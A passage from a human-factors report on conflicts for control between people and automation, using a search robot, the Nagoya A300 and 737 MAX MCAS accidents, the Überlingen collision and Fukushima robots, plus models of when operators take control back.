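# Distrust and the contest for control between people and autonomous systems

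## Control, trust and what a fight for control requires

A conflict for control occurs when a person and a machine can both steer the same robot, aircraft or piece of software, each tries to take or keep control of it, and each undoes what the other does. Designers have good reason to give control to both, since software can keep a robot moving when the radio link drops or the operator is busy, and a person can handle situations that nobody programmed for. Problems start when the two reach different decisions about which of them should have control. Distrust, the expectation that the other side will do the job badly, can contribute to this. But distrust alone is not enough to cause a fight for control, and some episodes that look like one have other causes.

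### A search robot with two drivers

Suppose a robot is searching a damaged building for victims. Its operator, at a safe distance, sees a camera picture and a map, and can either drive the robot by joypad or click a point on the map and let the navigation software drive there. The operator sets the centre of an office as the goal. On the way, they notice a hazard sign that is too small or too badly lit to read, and steer off the planned path to get closer. The software has no information about the detour. It detects that the robot has stopped making progress towards the goal, which its rules count as poor performance, so it switches to autonomous driving and heads for the goal. The operator has not finished reading the sign and switches back to manual control.

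Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, reported episodes of this kind with a real robot in a mock disaster site. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, describe conflict for control as a cycle in which the two agents keep overriding each other's commands. ("Agent" here covers people and machines alike.)

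Control authority is the power to direct a resource, such as a robot's motors, and to keep it or take it from another agent. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, treat it as a relation between two agents over one resource, so that whatever authority one gains, the other loses. Authority comes in grades, and a fight for control requires the grade that lets an agent take the resource while the other is using it. Tessier and Dehais point out that if both agents have this power, they can keep taking the resource from each other indefinitely.

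A takeover occurs when one agent takes control from another, with or without consent. An override is a takeover or an input that goes against what the other agent is doing. The software's switch at the hazard sign was both a takeover and an override.

The level of autonomy is how much of a task the machine decides and does itself. Thomas Sheridan published a ten-level scale in 1978. The search robot has only two levels, remote control by joypad and autonomous navigation, and a takeover moves it from one to the other. This makes it a case of traded control, in which one agent acts at a time. In shared control both agents' inputs act at once. A simple version blends them:

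command = (1 − *a*) × operator's input + *a* × software's input

Here *a* lies between 0 and 1. The operator drives when *a* is 0, the software drives when it is 1, and traded control switches between these two values. Choosing *a* is a form of arbitration, the rule or process that decides whose input takes effect when the operator and the software disagree. Such a disagreement appears as opposing simultaneous inputs under shared control and as switching back and forth under traded control.

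The robot is also under mixed-initiative control, so both the person and the machine may change who is in control. Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, define it as collaboration in which humans and robots seize the initiative from each other, or give it up, as opportunities arise during the mission. "Initiative" can be any element of the mission, from moving the wheels to setting the goals, and it counts as mixed only if each member has the authority to seize it. Jiang and Arkin insisted on this condition because in many systems called mixed-initiative, only the person could take control from the other. Chiou and colleagues call this human-initiative control.

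Jiang and Arkin also divide a mission into setting goals, planning and execution, and ask which of these both members can take over. The answer explains much of what happened with the search robot. Both the operator and the software could take over the driving, but only the operator set the goals. At the hazard sign, the operator changed the goal by steering somewhere else but didn't enter a new one, so the software kept pursuing the old goal.

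### Trust, distrust and self-confidence

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's 2004 review article, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as the attitude that another agent will help one achieve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust the navigation software and still not use it because they don't have time to switch it on. Similarly, an operator who takes back control does not necessarily distrust the system. Chiou and colleagues found in earlier work that operators tend to return to a level of autonomy they prefer, sometimes simply because they like to be in control.

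Self-confidence is a person's expectation of how well they would do the task themselves, and it can vary independently of trust. The operator at the hazard sign may think the software a good driver and still be sure that they can read a sign better than it can. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) therefore used separate questionnaire items to ask operators whether they trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time and whether they felt confident of completing the task.

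Distrust is the expectation that another agent will do the task badly or against one's goals, strong enough to stop one relying on it. Someone who has never seen the software drive may lack trust in it without distrusting it, because they have no expectation either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* quote the philosopher Karen Jones, who holds that trust and distrust are contraries with "a neutral space" between them. A person in the neutral space will probably watch and wait, whereas distrust prompts people to protect themselves, and taking the controls is an obvious way to do it.

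Researchers still dispute whether trust and distrust are two ends of one scale or two separate quantities. If they are separate, a person can have a good deal of both at once. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested the field's most common trust questionnaire on 1,485 people, who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work and rated them. The questionnaire's creators had treated its twelve items as a measure of one thing, but the new data fitted acceptably only when the seven trust items and the five distrust items formed separate factors. This is decent evidence for two quantities, but the distrust items are also the negatively worded ones, so some of the split may come from how people answer negative questions.

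Other support for the two-quantity view is weaker. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) says that work on this view mostly repeated common-sense assumptions without testing them. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, calls distrust a qualitatively distinct phenomenon, yet six of its seven dimensions of distrust are the opposites of its dimensions of trust, such as incompetence against competence and opaqueness against transparency. Someone investigating a conflict can leave the question open by asking about trust and distrust separately and not reading a low score on one as a high score on the other. Operators in the search-robot experiment said that they generally trusted the switching software but found it intrusive at times, which a single averaged score would have hidden.

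Lee and See use "distrust" more narrowly than this report does, to mean trust that falls short of what the automation can do. They would not say that an operator who rejects bad software for good reason distrusts it. Here, that rejection counts as distrust, and whether it is justified is a separate question.

### What it means for a machine to distrust a person

A machine's distrust of its operator, as in navigation software, is a low estimate of the person's competence or availability rather than a feeling. The machine computes this estimate, or its designers set it in advance.

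The search robot's software computes an estimate of competence, or something that stands in for it. A planning program works out how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal on an idealised map without unexpected obstacles. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed towards the goal, which gives the current error *e*, and keeps a running average *E* so that a brief hesitation does not count for much:

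*E*(now) = 0.06 × *e*(now) + 0.94 × *E*(previous)

When *E* reaches about 0.07 metres per second, the software changes the level of autonomy. A robot that makes no progress produces the maximum error of 0.1 metres per second, which raises the average from zero to above 0.07 after 20 readings. The calculation does not account for signs, curiosity or the operator's reasons. Its one exception is for a robot in reverse, because the designers assumed that an operator who backs up is getting out of a tight spot.

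An estimate of availability is based on whether the operator is paying attention, not on how well they drive. The software that Panagopoulos and colleagues built uses a webcam to track the angle of the operator's head. If the operator looks away from the screen while the robot is moving under manual control, the software switches to autonomous driving.

Some machines take control without estimating the operator's state. Tessier and Dehais mention systems that take over whenever the operator's action would break a fixed limit, such as the limits within which an aircraft can fly safely. The designers decided beforehand that a person who crosses the limit must be wrong. Even when a machine does measure the person, people have chosen what it measures and what counts as too low. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* about adaptive automation, which responds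 to changes in the person's state only within contexts and thresholds set by its designers or operators.

Chiou and colleagues set the search robot's threshold by replaying recordings of earlier operators, who had been free to switch control themselves, and looking for the values that best reproduced their switches. The threshold for poor driving therefore reflects when those operators gave up driving. They were travelling from one point to another and back. The threshold worked reasonably well for that task but poorly once operators began to explore.

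### The conditions for a conflict

Two agents with access to the same controls can work together for hours without a fight. A conflict for control requires four things at the same time:

- Both the person and the machine can take control from the other.
- They assess the situation differently.
- At least one of them expects the other to do badly if left in control.
- No rule that both sides accept settles who gives way.

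Removing any one of these conditions can prevent a fight for control. If only the operator can switch control, even strong distrust of the software leads to just a single takeover. If the two sides' assessments agree, a takeover can be welcome. For example, an operator who leaves the robot idle to sketch a victim's position for the rescue team has no reason to object when the software drives on. If neither side expects the other to do badly, they may disagree about the best route and still let whoever is driving continue. An accepted rule, such as one that the software never interrupts an operator who has pressed a "busy" button, settles who drives even when the two sides rate each other poorly. The software accepts such a rule only in the sense that its program follows it.

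A distrustful operator expects the software to perform badly. The operator's power to take over comes from the system's design, and the operator and software can assess a situation differently without any distrust. At the hazard sign, their assessments differed because information was missing. Chiou and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to a mismatch between the operator's and the software's standards of ideal performance, with the software optimising a route to a goal that no longer applied. Distrust can, however, weaken an accepted rule, since an operator who has come to expect bad driving may stop honouring an agreement to let the software finish.

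The software's side of the condition is clear in the example, since its estimate of the operator's driving had fallen low enough to trigger a takeover. Whether the operator distrusted the software is open to argument. The definition fits, because they expected the software to drive away from the sign, against their goal at that moment, and refused to rely on it. Yet the same person might have readily let the software drive the next corridor. Lee and See say that trust can attach to one function of a system, or to one moment, rather than to the whole, and distrust can be just as local. If the operator only expected the software to lack the current goal, they would need a way to tell it the goal. That would not change a settled belief that the software drives badly.

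### Malfunction and mode confusion

Not every struggle at the controls meets these conditions. In a plain malfunction, a part does not work as designed. For example, the robot's laser scanner returns noise, the robot creeps or gets stuck, and the operator takes over and drives it clear. If the software does not interfere, one takeover solves the problem. At the hazard sign, every component worked to specification, so replacing parts would not have helped.

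The line between a malfunction and a contest for control is less sharp when the faulty part is the one making decisions. Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, studied both automation failures and autonomy failures in teams running a simulated drone. In the automation failures, a display stopped working, and team members got round the problem by passing each other the missing information. In the autonomy failures, the supposedly autonomous pilot (in fact a trained experimenter in another room) gave wrong information or took wrong actions. Team members had to keep sending corrections, which looks much more like a contest from outside. It is still a malfunction as long as the pilot is not keeping control because it rates its teammates poorly. A malfunction can also start a real conflict, if a bad sensor makes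 the software rate a competent operator as failing.

In mode confusion, the person does not know what the machine is doing or which of them is in control. In the standard example, from aviation, the autopilot has disconnected without the crew noticing, so nobody is flying the plane. Tessier and Dehais class such "automation surprises" as authority conflicts, but separating mode confusion from fights for control is more useful because the remedies differ. A crew that does not know who is flying needs a better indication of the mode, whereas an operator fighting the search robot for its motors usually knows who controls them and wants that control back. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of breakdowns with AI coding agents, suggests that mode confusion arises easily with newer software because the agent reads a request, chooses an operation and runs it within what the person sees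 as a single chat turn.

Clear announcements help to distinguish an operator who disagrees with a change in the level of autonomy from one who is confused by it. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues marked every change with an alarm sound, a spoken message and a notice on the screen. An operator who reverses a change after all three signals has probably noticed it and disagrees. If the system switches silently, the same reversal could come from disagreement or confusion. Disagreement can also lead to confusion if control keeps switching. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin found that repeated switching left operators confused about what they should be doing. If a log ends with a confused operator, an investigator therefore has to check whether the confusion began before or after the first takeover.

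## Recognising the failure patterns

When something goes wrong in a vehicle that a person and a machine can both steer, the first evidence is usually a log of who had control, what each commanded and how the vehicle moved. The log can show that the two worked against each other, but rarely why. Possible reasons include distrust, confusion, a faulty sensor, and a design that gives the person no effective way to stop the machine. The table describes six patterns by what an investigator can observe.

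| Pattern | Who does what | What the log shows | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated mutual override | Each side takes control back soon after the other has taken it | Control changes hands many times at short intervals | One side gives up, or time or battery power runs out |
| Opposed inputs | Both sides act on the vehicle at once, in opposite directions | Two opposite commands that both grow while the vehicle barely responds | One input stops or reaches its limit, and the vehicle moves sharply |
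| Unidentified override | The machine acts against a person who cannot tell what is acting or why | Machine inputs, each followed by a correction, without use of the switch that would stop them | The person finds the switch, or the corrections fall behind |
| Opposite orders | Two authorities give one crew or machine incompatible instructions | Two instructions that overlap in time, only one of them followed | A rule ranks the two authorities, or the outcome depends on luck |
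| Mutual waiting | Each side holds back because it expects the other to act | No command from either side while the task needs one | A time limit, an alarm or an outside event |
| Non-use | The person switches the autonomy off or never switches it on | One takeover and no return, or no autonomous operation at all | The person does the whole task by hand |

Failure patterns can overlap, and which ones an investigator can see depends on what the log stores. A log that stores only the current mode won't show opposed inputs, because the person and the system can push against each other for a long time without the mode changing.

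### Repeated mutual override

The search robot and its operator fell into this pattern at the hazard sign. In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) deliberately produced it to measure its effect on the person.

Thirteen staff members of ISAE, a French aerospace institute, controlled a real robot outdoors while they stayed in a closed room. All had operated robots before. They had to find a metal target and compare the short messages on its two sides, which meant bringing the robot's camera within 1.5 metres of it. In "supervised" mode the robot navigated by itself. Moving the joystick gave the participant control, and releasing it returned control to the software. While each participant was busy at the target, an experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the software started to drive the robot back to base.

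When the robot's battery ran low, the battery icon on the screen turned orange above a "Low battery" message, the word "Supervised" flashed twice, and the mission display changed to "Back to base". The participants had learned these signs and practised the correct response, which was to let the robot return to base. Nine of the thirteen kept taking over instead. Whenever they released the joystick, the robot rolled away, and they drove it back to the target. The robot's behaviour surprised all nine, and they said afterwards that they had not noticed the low battery or any other change on the screen. An eye tracker and a heart monitor recorded clear differences between them and the other four.

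| During the low-battery episode | Nine who kept taking over | Four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| Average heart rate above resting level | 16.8 beats per minute | 3.2 beats per minute |
| Viewing time spent on the camera picture | 95.4% | 82.1% |
| Average number of screen areas looked at | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| People who looked at the battery icon | None | All four |

Dehais and colleagues conclude that conflict raises stress and narrows attention. Tessier and Dehais describe a vicious circle, in which the person concentrates on winning the dispute, misses the information that would explain it, and so carries on. The measurements fit this account but don't establish where the circle starts. The nine had already been spending increasing time on the camera picture before the battery event, while the four who coped had lower heart rates and looked around the screen more from early in the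 mission. Narrow attention may therefore have been as much a cause of the conflict as a result of it. The groups are too small for a statistical comparison, which Dehais and colleagues did not attempt.

A second experiment, with 11 people, gives better evidence of why the conflict continued. Tessier and Dehais report that when the conflict began, a message replaced the camera picture for four seconds, saying that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. Nine people gave control back immediately, so missing information seems to explain most of the overriding. The other two disagreed with the software's assessment of the risk. They said they understood the problem but thought they had time to finish before the battery ran out. Neither experiment recorded distrust of the robot.

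These results also mean that an investigator can't infer from a logged announcement that the operator noticed it. Most participants saw none of the three signals on the screen. The search robot's announcements included a sound and a spoken message, which are harder to miss, but Tessier and Dehais cite flight-simulator experiments in which pilots caught up in a conflict also neglected audible alarms.

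### Opposed inputs at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300 from Taipei, was approaching Nagoya with the first officer flying and the captain monitoring. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed the approach second by second in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

The conflict involved two surfaces on the tail. Pushing or pulling the control wheel moves the elevators, which are flaps hinged to the horizontal stabiliser. The trim system tilts the whole stabiliser. The autopilot can move both. On this aircraft, a pilot who pushed hard enough could overpower the autopilot at the elevators, but the autopilot would keep tilting the stabiliser the other way. In the table, a more negative stabiliser angle means a stronger nose-up effect.

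| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser | Elevators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:14:05 | First officer accidentally triggers the go-around lever, which adds thrust for a climb | −5.3° | 0–1° nose-down |
| 11:14:18 | Both autopilots come on in go-around mode while the first officer pushes the wheel | −5.3°, starting to move | 3.5° nose-down |
| About 11:14:36 | Stabiliser comes close to its nose-up limit | −12.3° | 8.5° nose-down |
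| 11:14:49 | First officer switches both autopilots off | −12.3° | Further nose-down |
| 11:14:57 | An automatic protection adds thrust | −12.3° | 9.9° nose-down |
| 11:15:03 | Captain takes over | −12.3° | Near the nose-down limit |
| 11:15:11 | Captain gives up the landing and adds thrust | −12.3°, then slowly reducing | Captain still pushing |
| 11:15:45 | Aircraft hits the ground | | |

At first the two inputs almost cancelled out. The aircraft flew level and then began to descend, much as the crew wanted, while the elevators and the stabiliser both moved further from their normal positions. But the stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so moving the stabiliser one degree has a much larger effect than moving the elevators one degree. The nose began to rise even though the first officer was still pushing.

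Switching off the autopilots stopped them from opposing the pilots but left the stabiliser where it was. Two seconds later the first officer told the captain, "I still cannot push it down." As the aircraft slowed, its flight envelope protection, which acts when an aircraft nears its limits, increased the thrust and raised the nose further. After the captain added thrust for a second attempt at landing, the nose rose to about 40 degrees and the aircraft stalled. It crashed 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

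The captain had noticed the wrong mode. He told the first officer to disengage it and twice warned him that it was still on, but he also kept telling him to push the wheel. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission considered three explanations for this. The captain may not have known that the autopilots were on, may have believed that the first officer had cancelled go-around mode, or may have thought that a pilot could overpower the autopilot. He had flown the Boeing 747, and the A300 allowed pilots to help the autopilot with the wheel in some other phases of an approach. The investigators could not establish who had switched the autopilots on. The captain may have done it without telling the first officer, or the first officer may have pressed the switch by accident while pushing the wheel.

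All three explanations involve confusion, and none involves the pilots expecting the autopilot to fly badly. The autopilot was executing its current mode and made no estimate of the pilots. Nagoya therefore looks like a fight for control but lacks one of the conditions for one, because there is no evidence that either side rated the other poorly.

The aircraft's design also contributed. The crew could switch the autopilots off with a button, and eventually did, but pushing the wheel did not disconnect them in go-around mode. No warning directly alerted the crew to the stabiliser's position. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission lists the missing warning and an uninstalled modification among twelve contributing factors. The modification would have disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus had classed it as recommended,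 and made it mandatory only after the accident.

The strongest sign of the opposed inputs was the unusual force needed to hold the wheel. Only the first officer could feel it, and he did not report it until after he switched off the autopilots. Investigators of similar cases should therefore look at the force on the controls, if the recorder stores it, as well as their position.

### Overrides the crew could not identify

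On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could tilt the stabiliser to lower the nose when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A false reading could therefore trigger a nose-down command in an aircraft that was flying normally.

This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Australian Aviation's *Indonesia releases preliminary report on Lion Air crash* (2018) quotes the flight recorder data. The left and right sensors differed by about 20 degrees until the end of the recording. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall for most of the flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, automatic trim moved the nose down for 10 seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up.

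The contest continued for most of the flight. According to Fortune (2018), the trim system moved more than 30 times. The pilots pulled back on the column and repeatedly trimmed in the opposite direction, which stopped MCAS only temporarily. The aircraft gained and lost moderate height but remained in stable flight until the final dive. During roughly the last 30 seconds, the pilots' trim inputs seem to have weakened, and the aircraft lost about 5,000 feet in 20 seconds.

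The pilots' trim inputs were a response to an aircraft that kept lowering its nose. Distrust of MCAS, the system they were working against, cannot explain those inputs, because they had never heard of it. The Phnom Penh Post quotes the finding in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training contained information about MCAS. In a log, though, this looks much like repeated mutual override, with some opposed input through the column.

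The same aircraft had behaved in the same way on its previous flight, and that crew regained control. FlightGlobal reports that they worked through the checklist for a runaway stabiliser, meaning one that moves without a command, and used the cut-out switches to disconnect the electric trim. KNKT thought their knowledge of a recent repair involving the sensor may have helped. Pilots therefore had the authority to stop MCAS, but they could use it only once they recognised which problem they had. The next crew had less information. One contributing factor, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, was that the maintenance log did not mention the continuous stall warning or the use of the checklist.

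The causes were faulty sensing, missing information and a design that let one bad sensor trigger repeated nose-down commands. The Jakarta Post (2019) quotes KNKT as saying that the designers' assumptions about how pilots would respond followed industry guidelines but were wrong. KNKT also criticised the crew's manual flying, use of checklists and communication, but noted how many alerts they had to deal with. Boeing says it has since changed MCAS so that it needs agreement between both sensors, activates only once in response to a false reading, and applies only as much force as pilots can overcome with the column.

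Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading, but it is less clear that its crew faced an override they couldn't identify. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes four nose-down activations of MCAS after the left sensor failed just after take-off. MCAS had been disclosed by then, and Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that after the Lion Air crash, regulators in Ethiopia and elsewhere had ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for countering uncommanded stabiliser movement, but had not required formal training.

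Investigators disagree about how much the crew could have done. The official Ethiopian report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, caused by a false sensor reading, and an activation it calls unrecoverable. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes this finding. The NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, replied that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. It wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of trim and thrust, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*.

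Both agencies accept that the sensor data were wrong, although the NTSB blames a probable bird strike and says that the Ethiopian investigators left out its evidence for this. They disagree about whether the crew had enough practical authority, and neither position depends on distrust. SKYbrary also describes the crew trying to keep the autopilot engaged, which is hard to reconcile with a general distrust of automation.

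Pilots can fail to understand an override even when they have recently studied it. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) searched a model of an autopilot for mode changes a pilot might miss. They found three and tested them on ten light-aircraft pilots in a flight simulator. Before the test, each pilot had to explain the autopilot's logic and practise recovering from all three situations.

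In one situation, air traffic control told pilots to level off below another aircraft. The autopilot began to climb because the speed was within five knots of the limit and climbing would slow the aircraft. One pilot avoided the problem by changing the aircraft's configuration. Of the nine who encountered it, eight climbed past the assigned height, and they said afterwards that they had not noticed the change of mode or the missed altitude. They had been busy entering instructions into the autopilot.

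In another situation the autopilot stopped a descent and levelled off. Eight of the nine pilots who encountered this noticed something was wrong, but only one solved the problem and only one said he had understood it. The others thought the autopilot had failed, although it had worked as designed. Confusion like this could easily lead to distrust later, so an investigator who hears a pilot call an autopilot unreliable should check whether the pilot formed that opinion before or after the episode.

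*What the heck is it doing?*, by Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, describes the same mistake in a real drone test in July 2011. When it began to rain, a safety pilot took manual control of a small unmanned helicopter and happened to fly it over its first waypoint, which the software then counted as reached. When the rain stopped and the pilot handed back control, the helicopter headed for the second waypoint, but the team expected it to resume the route to the first. None of the roughly dozen people checking the flight interpreted its behaviour correctly. They took it for a failure and began to panic, although the handover had appeared successful, no part was faulty and no one was fighting for control.

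### Opposite orders over Überlingen

A Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. The Tupolev's crew had full control of their aircraft but received opposite instructions from a person and a machine. The two aircraft had been approaching each other at about 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and issues resolution advisories, which are instructions to climb or descend. TCAS does not steer the aircraft itself.

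The official account is the German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004). The sequence here combines the timeline in the investigators' appendix with timings Learmount reported from the flight recorders and air traffic control tapes. At about 21:34:49 UTC the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend, and its crew began descending within seven seconds. At about 21:34:56 TCAS instructed them to climb. Seven seconds later the controller repeated the order to descend, and they continued down.

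The Boeing's TCAS had meanwhile issued an instruction to descend, and its crew complied at once, so both aircraft were descending towards the same point. According to the BFU's timeline, the Boeing's crew reported their descent to the controller at 21:35:19, and the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to increase climb at 21:35:24. The aircraft collided eight seconds later at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

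The remarks "It says 'climb'" and "He is guiding us down" in the BFU's cockpit transcript show that the Tupolev's crew had noticed the contradiction between TCAS and the controller. They followed the controller, but the transcript doesn't show that they considered TCAS unreliable. They may have thought that a controller's order took priority, or that the controller had information that TCAS lacked.

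Some evidence supports the second possibility. The second order to descend mentioned traffic at two o'clock, to the right, when the Boeing was at ten o'clock, to the left. Peter Ladkin argues on the University of Bielefeld's page *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* that this may have made the crew believe there was a third aircraft that their TCAS did not display. He adds that the official report confirmed this conjecture. Such a false picture of the traffic could lead a crew to ignore the climb instruction even if they had no settled distrust of TCAS.

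FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the Tupolev's crew never told the controller about their TCAS advisory, so he did not know he was contradicting it. He therefore had no reason to withdraw his order. doc.surf's summary of the investigators' findings names shortcomings in Swiss air traffic control and ambiguous procedures for using TCAS as the main causes. TCAS had correctly detected the threat and the crew had the authority to follow either instruction, but the record shows confusion and no clear rule for choosing between them.

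FlightGlobal also quotes Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, as saying that resolution advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. Under this rule, the crew do not have to judge in half a minute whether the controller or TCAS is more reliable. An investigator needs to know what each authority ordered, when the crew received each order, and which rule they had learned. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew had control throughout, so a log of who had control would have looked normal.

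### Both sides waiting

In theory, a person and a machine could each hold back because it expects the other to act, but none of the accidents and experiments described here is a documented case of this. Tessier and Dehais describe a state in which two agents may both use a resource but neither may take it from the other, so each has to wait until the other releases it. They treat this as cooperation, but it would become a failure if the agent in control stopped working without releasing the resource, or if each left the next move to the other.

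The closest experimental case is a situation in the simulator study by Pizziol and colleagues. As the aircraft approached 11,000 feet, where the autopilot was supposed to level it off, a brief overspeed disconnected the autopilot. The overspeed alarm had priority and suppressed the disconnection alarm. The aircraft kept climbing with nobody controlling its altitude, because the pilots expected the autopilot to level it off.

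All ten pilots noticed the problem, probably because they were watching the altimeter as they approached the assigned height. Their first useful action came between 3 and 37 seconds after the disconnection, and half took 18 seconds or more, although pressing one button was enough to correct the problem. Three still missed the assigned height by more than 500 feet. Only the pilots were waiting in this case, since the autopilot was off.

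A case involving an MD-88 airliner's autopilot has the same limitation. Pizziol and colleagues describe how the pilot set a target altitude and then changed the climb mode just as the autopilot was starting to level off. This cancelled the levelling-off without the pilot realising, and the aircraft climbed past the target. The pilot said, "Oops, it didn't arm". Both cases show confusion about which functions were active. To establish mutual waiting, an investigator would need evidence from both sides, for example that the machine had paused for approval and that the person had seen the pause but assumed the machine would resume by itself.

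### Autonomy switched off or never used

After a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in March 2011, plant workers used robots to inspect the buildings and reactors. Chiou and colleagues write that newly trained operators drove robots remotely for many hours while wearing protective suits. They also say the robots had various autonomous functions but were used only by remote control because of a lack of trust.

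This is the only case here in which a source names distrust as the cause, but the evidence is thin. Chiou and colleagues make the claim in one sentence of an introduction, citing a 2013 article by Nagatani and colleagues on the emergency response, and provide no operator interviews or records of the decision. They attribute the distrust to industries where mistakes have serious consequences, which suggests that an organisation made the decision rather than the person at the controls. An operator may have been willing to use a function that a manager had ruled out.

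Operators may have avoided the autonomous functions for other reasons. Chiou and colleagues say that disaster robots usually remain under remote control because damaged buildings are unpredictable and the work requires human judgement. If the navigation software could not cope with rubble, refusing to use it would have been justified distrust. But operators who had no training in the functions, or did not know they existed, may have neither trusted nor distrusted them.

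Non-use avoids conflict over control but leaves the operator to do all the work. In Chiou and colleagues' experiment with a real search robot, operators rated pure remote control as harder than either arrangement that let them switch to autonomous driving. Operators at Fukushima also had to cope with radiation alarms and long shifts in protective suits.

Switching a machine off can nevertheless be right, as it was on the Lion Air aircraft's flight the day before the crash. That crew disconnected the electric trim after it had repeatedly pushed the nose down, and they landed safely. Their log would show a function going off and staying off, as would the log of a crew that disliked automation on principle. An investigator can tell these cases apart by checking whether the machine had malfunctioned beforehand. When nobody ever switched a function on, as at Fukushima, there is no earlier malfunction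 to check for, so the investigator has to find out who made the decision and what they knew about the function at the time.

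## Predicting when the person will take control back

Whether an operator takes control back from a machine depends on how well they expect the machine and themselves to perform, how hard it is to take over, and how much of the machine's recent work they can see. Several models that include these factors reproduce many past choices, but they are much worse at predicting what a particular operator will do next.

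### Trust compared with self-confidence

Much of the early evidence comes from a simulated plant for pasteurising juice, where participants could set the pumps and heater by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. Muir proposed in 1994 that trust in such machines partly resembles trust between people. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, tested this in two experiments and found that operators' trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. They also concluded that trust starts as faith in the machine and only later depends on its record. But Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the study with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

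Trust in the machine does not alone determine whether an operator takes control, because an operator who distrusts an automatic pump may have even less faith in their own pumping. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) therefore asked operators to rate both their trust in the automation and their confidence in working by hand. Over four experiments with the pasteurisation plant, he compared these ratings with how operators divided the work between themselves and the automatic controllers. In a 1994 article with the same title, Lee and Moray reported that operators use the automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and work by hand when their self-confidence is higher. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites a 2003 study by de Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis that found the same.

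People in these experiments seldom used the automation for only part of a trial. A small change in the comparison could therefore move someone from fully automatic to fully manual control. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, simulated operators who behaved in this way and fitted a curve to their choices:

probability of automatic control (%) = 100 / (1 + e^(−5.13 × (*x* + 0.09)))

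Here *x* is trust minus self-confidence, each on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. When the two are equal, the probability of automatic control is about 61%, because these operators leaned slightly towards automation. It rises to 95% when trust is higher by 0.5 and falls to 11% when self-confidence is higher by 0.5. These operators were simulated, but Gao and Lee say curves of this shape also fit real operators' choices.

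Other influences on the choice make the comparison harder to use for prediction. Lee and Moray found that the choice also depended on whether the operator had just been using the automation, and on personal leanings towards one kind of control. Such leanings can be strong. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues found that operators with a strongly internal locus of control, who see events as the result of their own actions, trusted the search robot less when only they could switch control. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley concluded that the use of automation is difficult to predict because individuals differ widely and because trust, workload and risk interact.

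A failure also lowers trust by more than a success raises it. Lee and Moray found this in a 1992 experiment in which the automation failed in two of 50 trials, and *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* found the same imbalance. It also objects to treating trust and self-confidence as independent, and suggests that they are probably linked because self-confidence is closely associated with actual ability. If so, a designer can't simply measure an operator's self-confidence once in training and then track trust separately. The experiment avoided part of the problem by measuring how well people performed without the automation instead of asking how confident they felt.

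### Why the switch comes late

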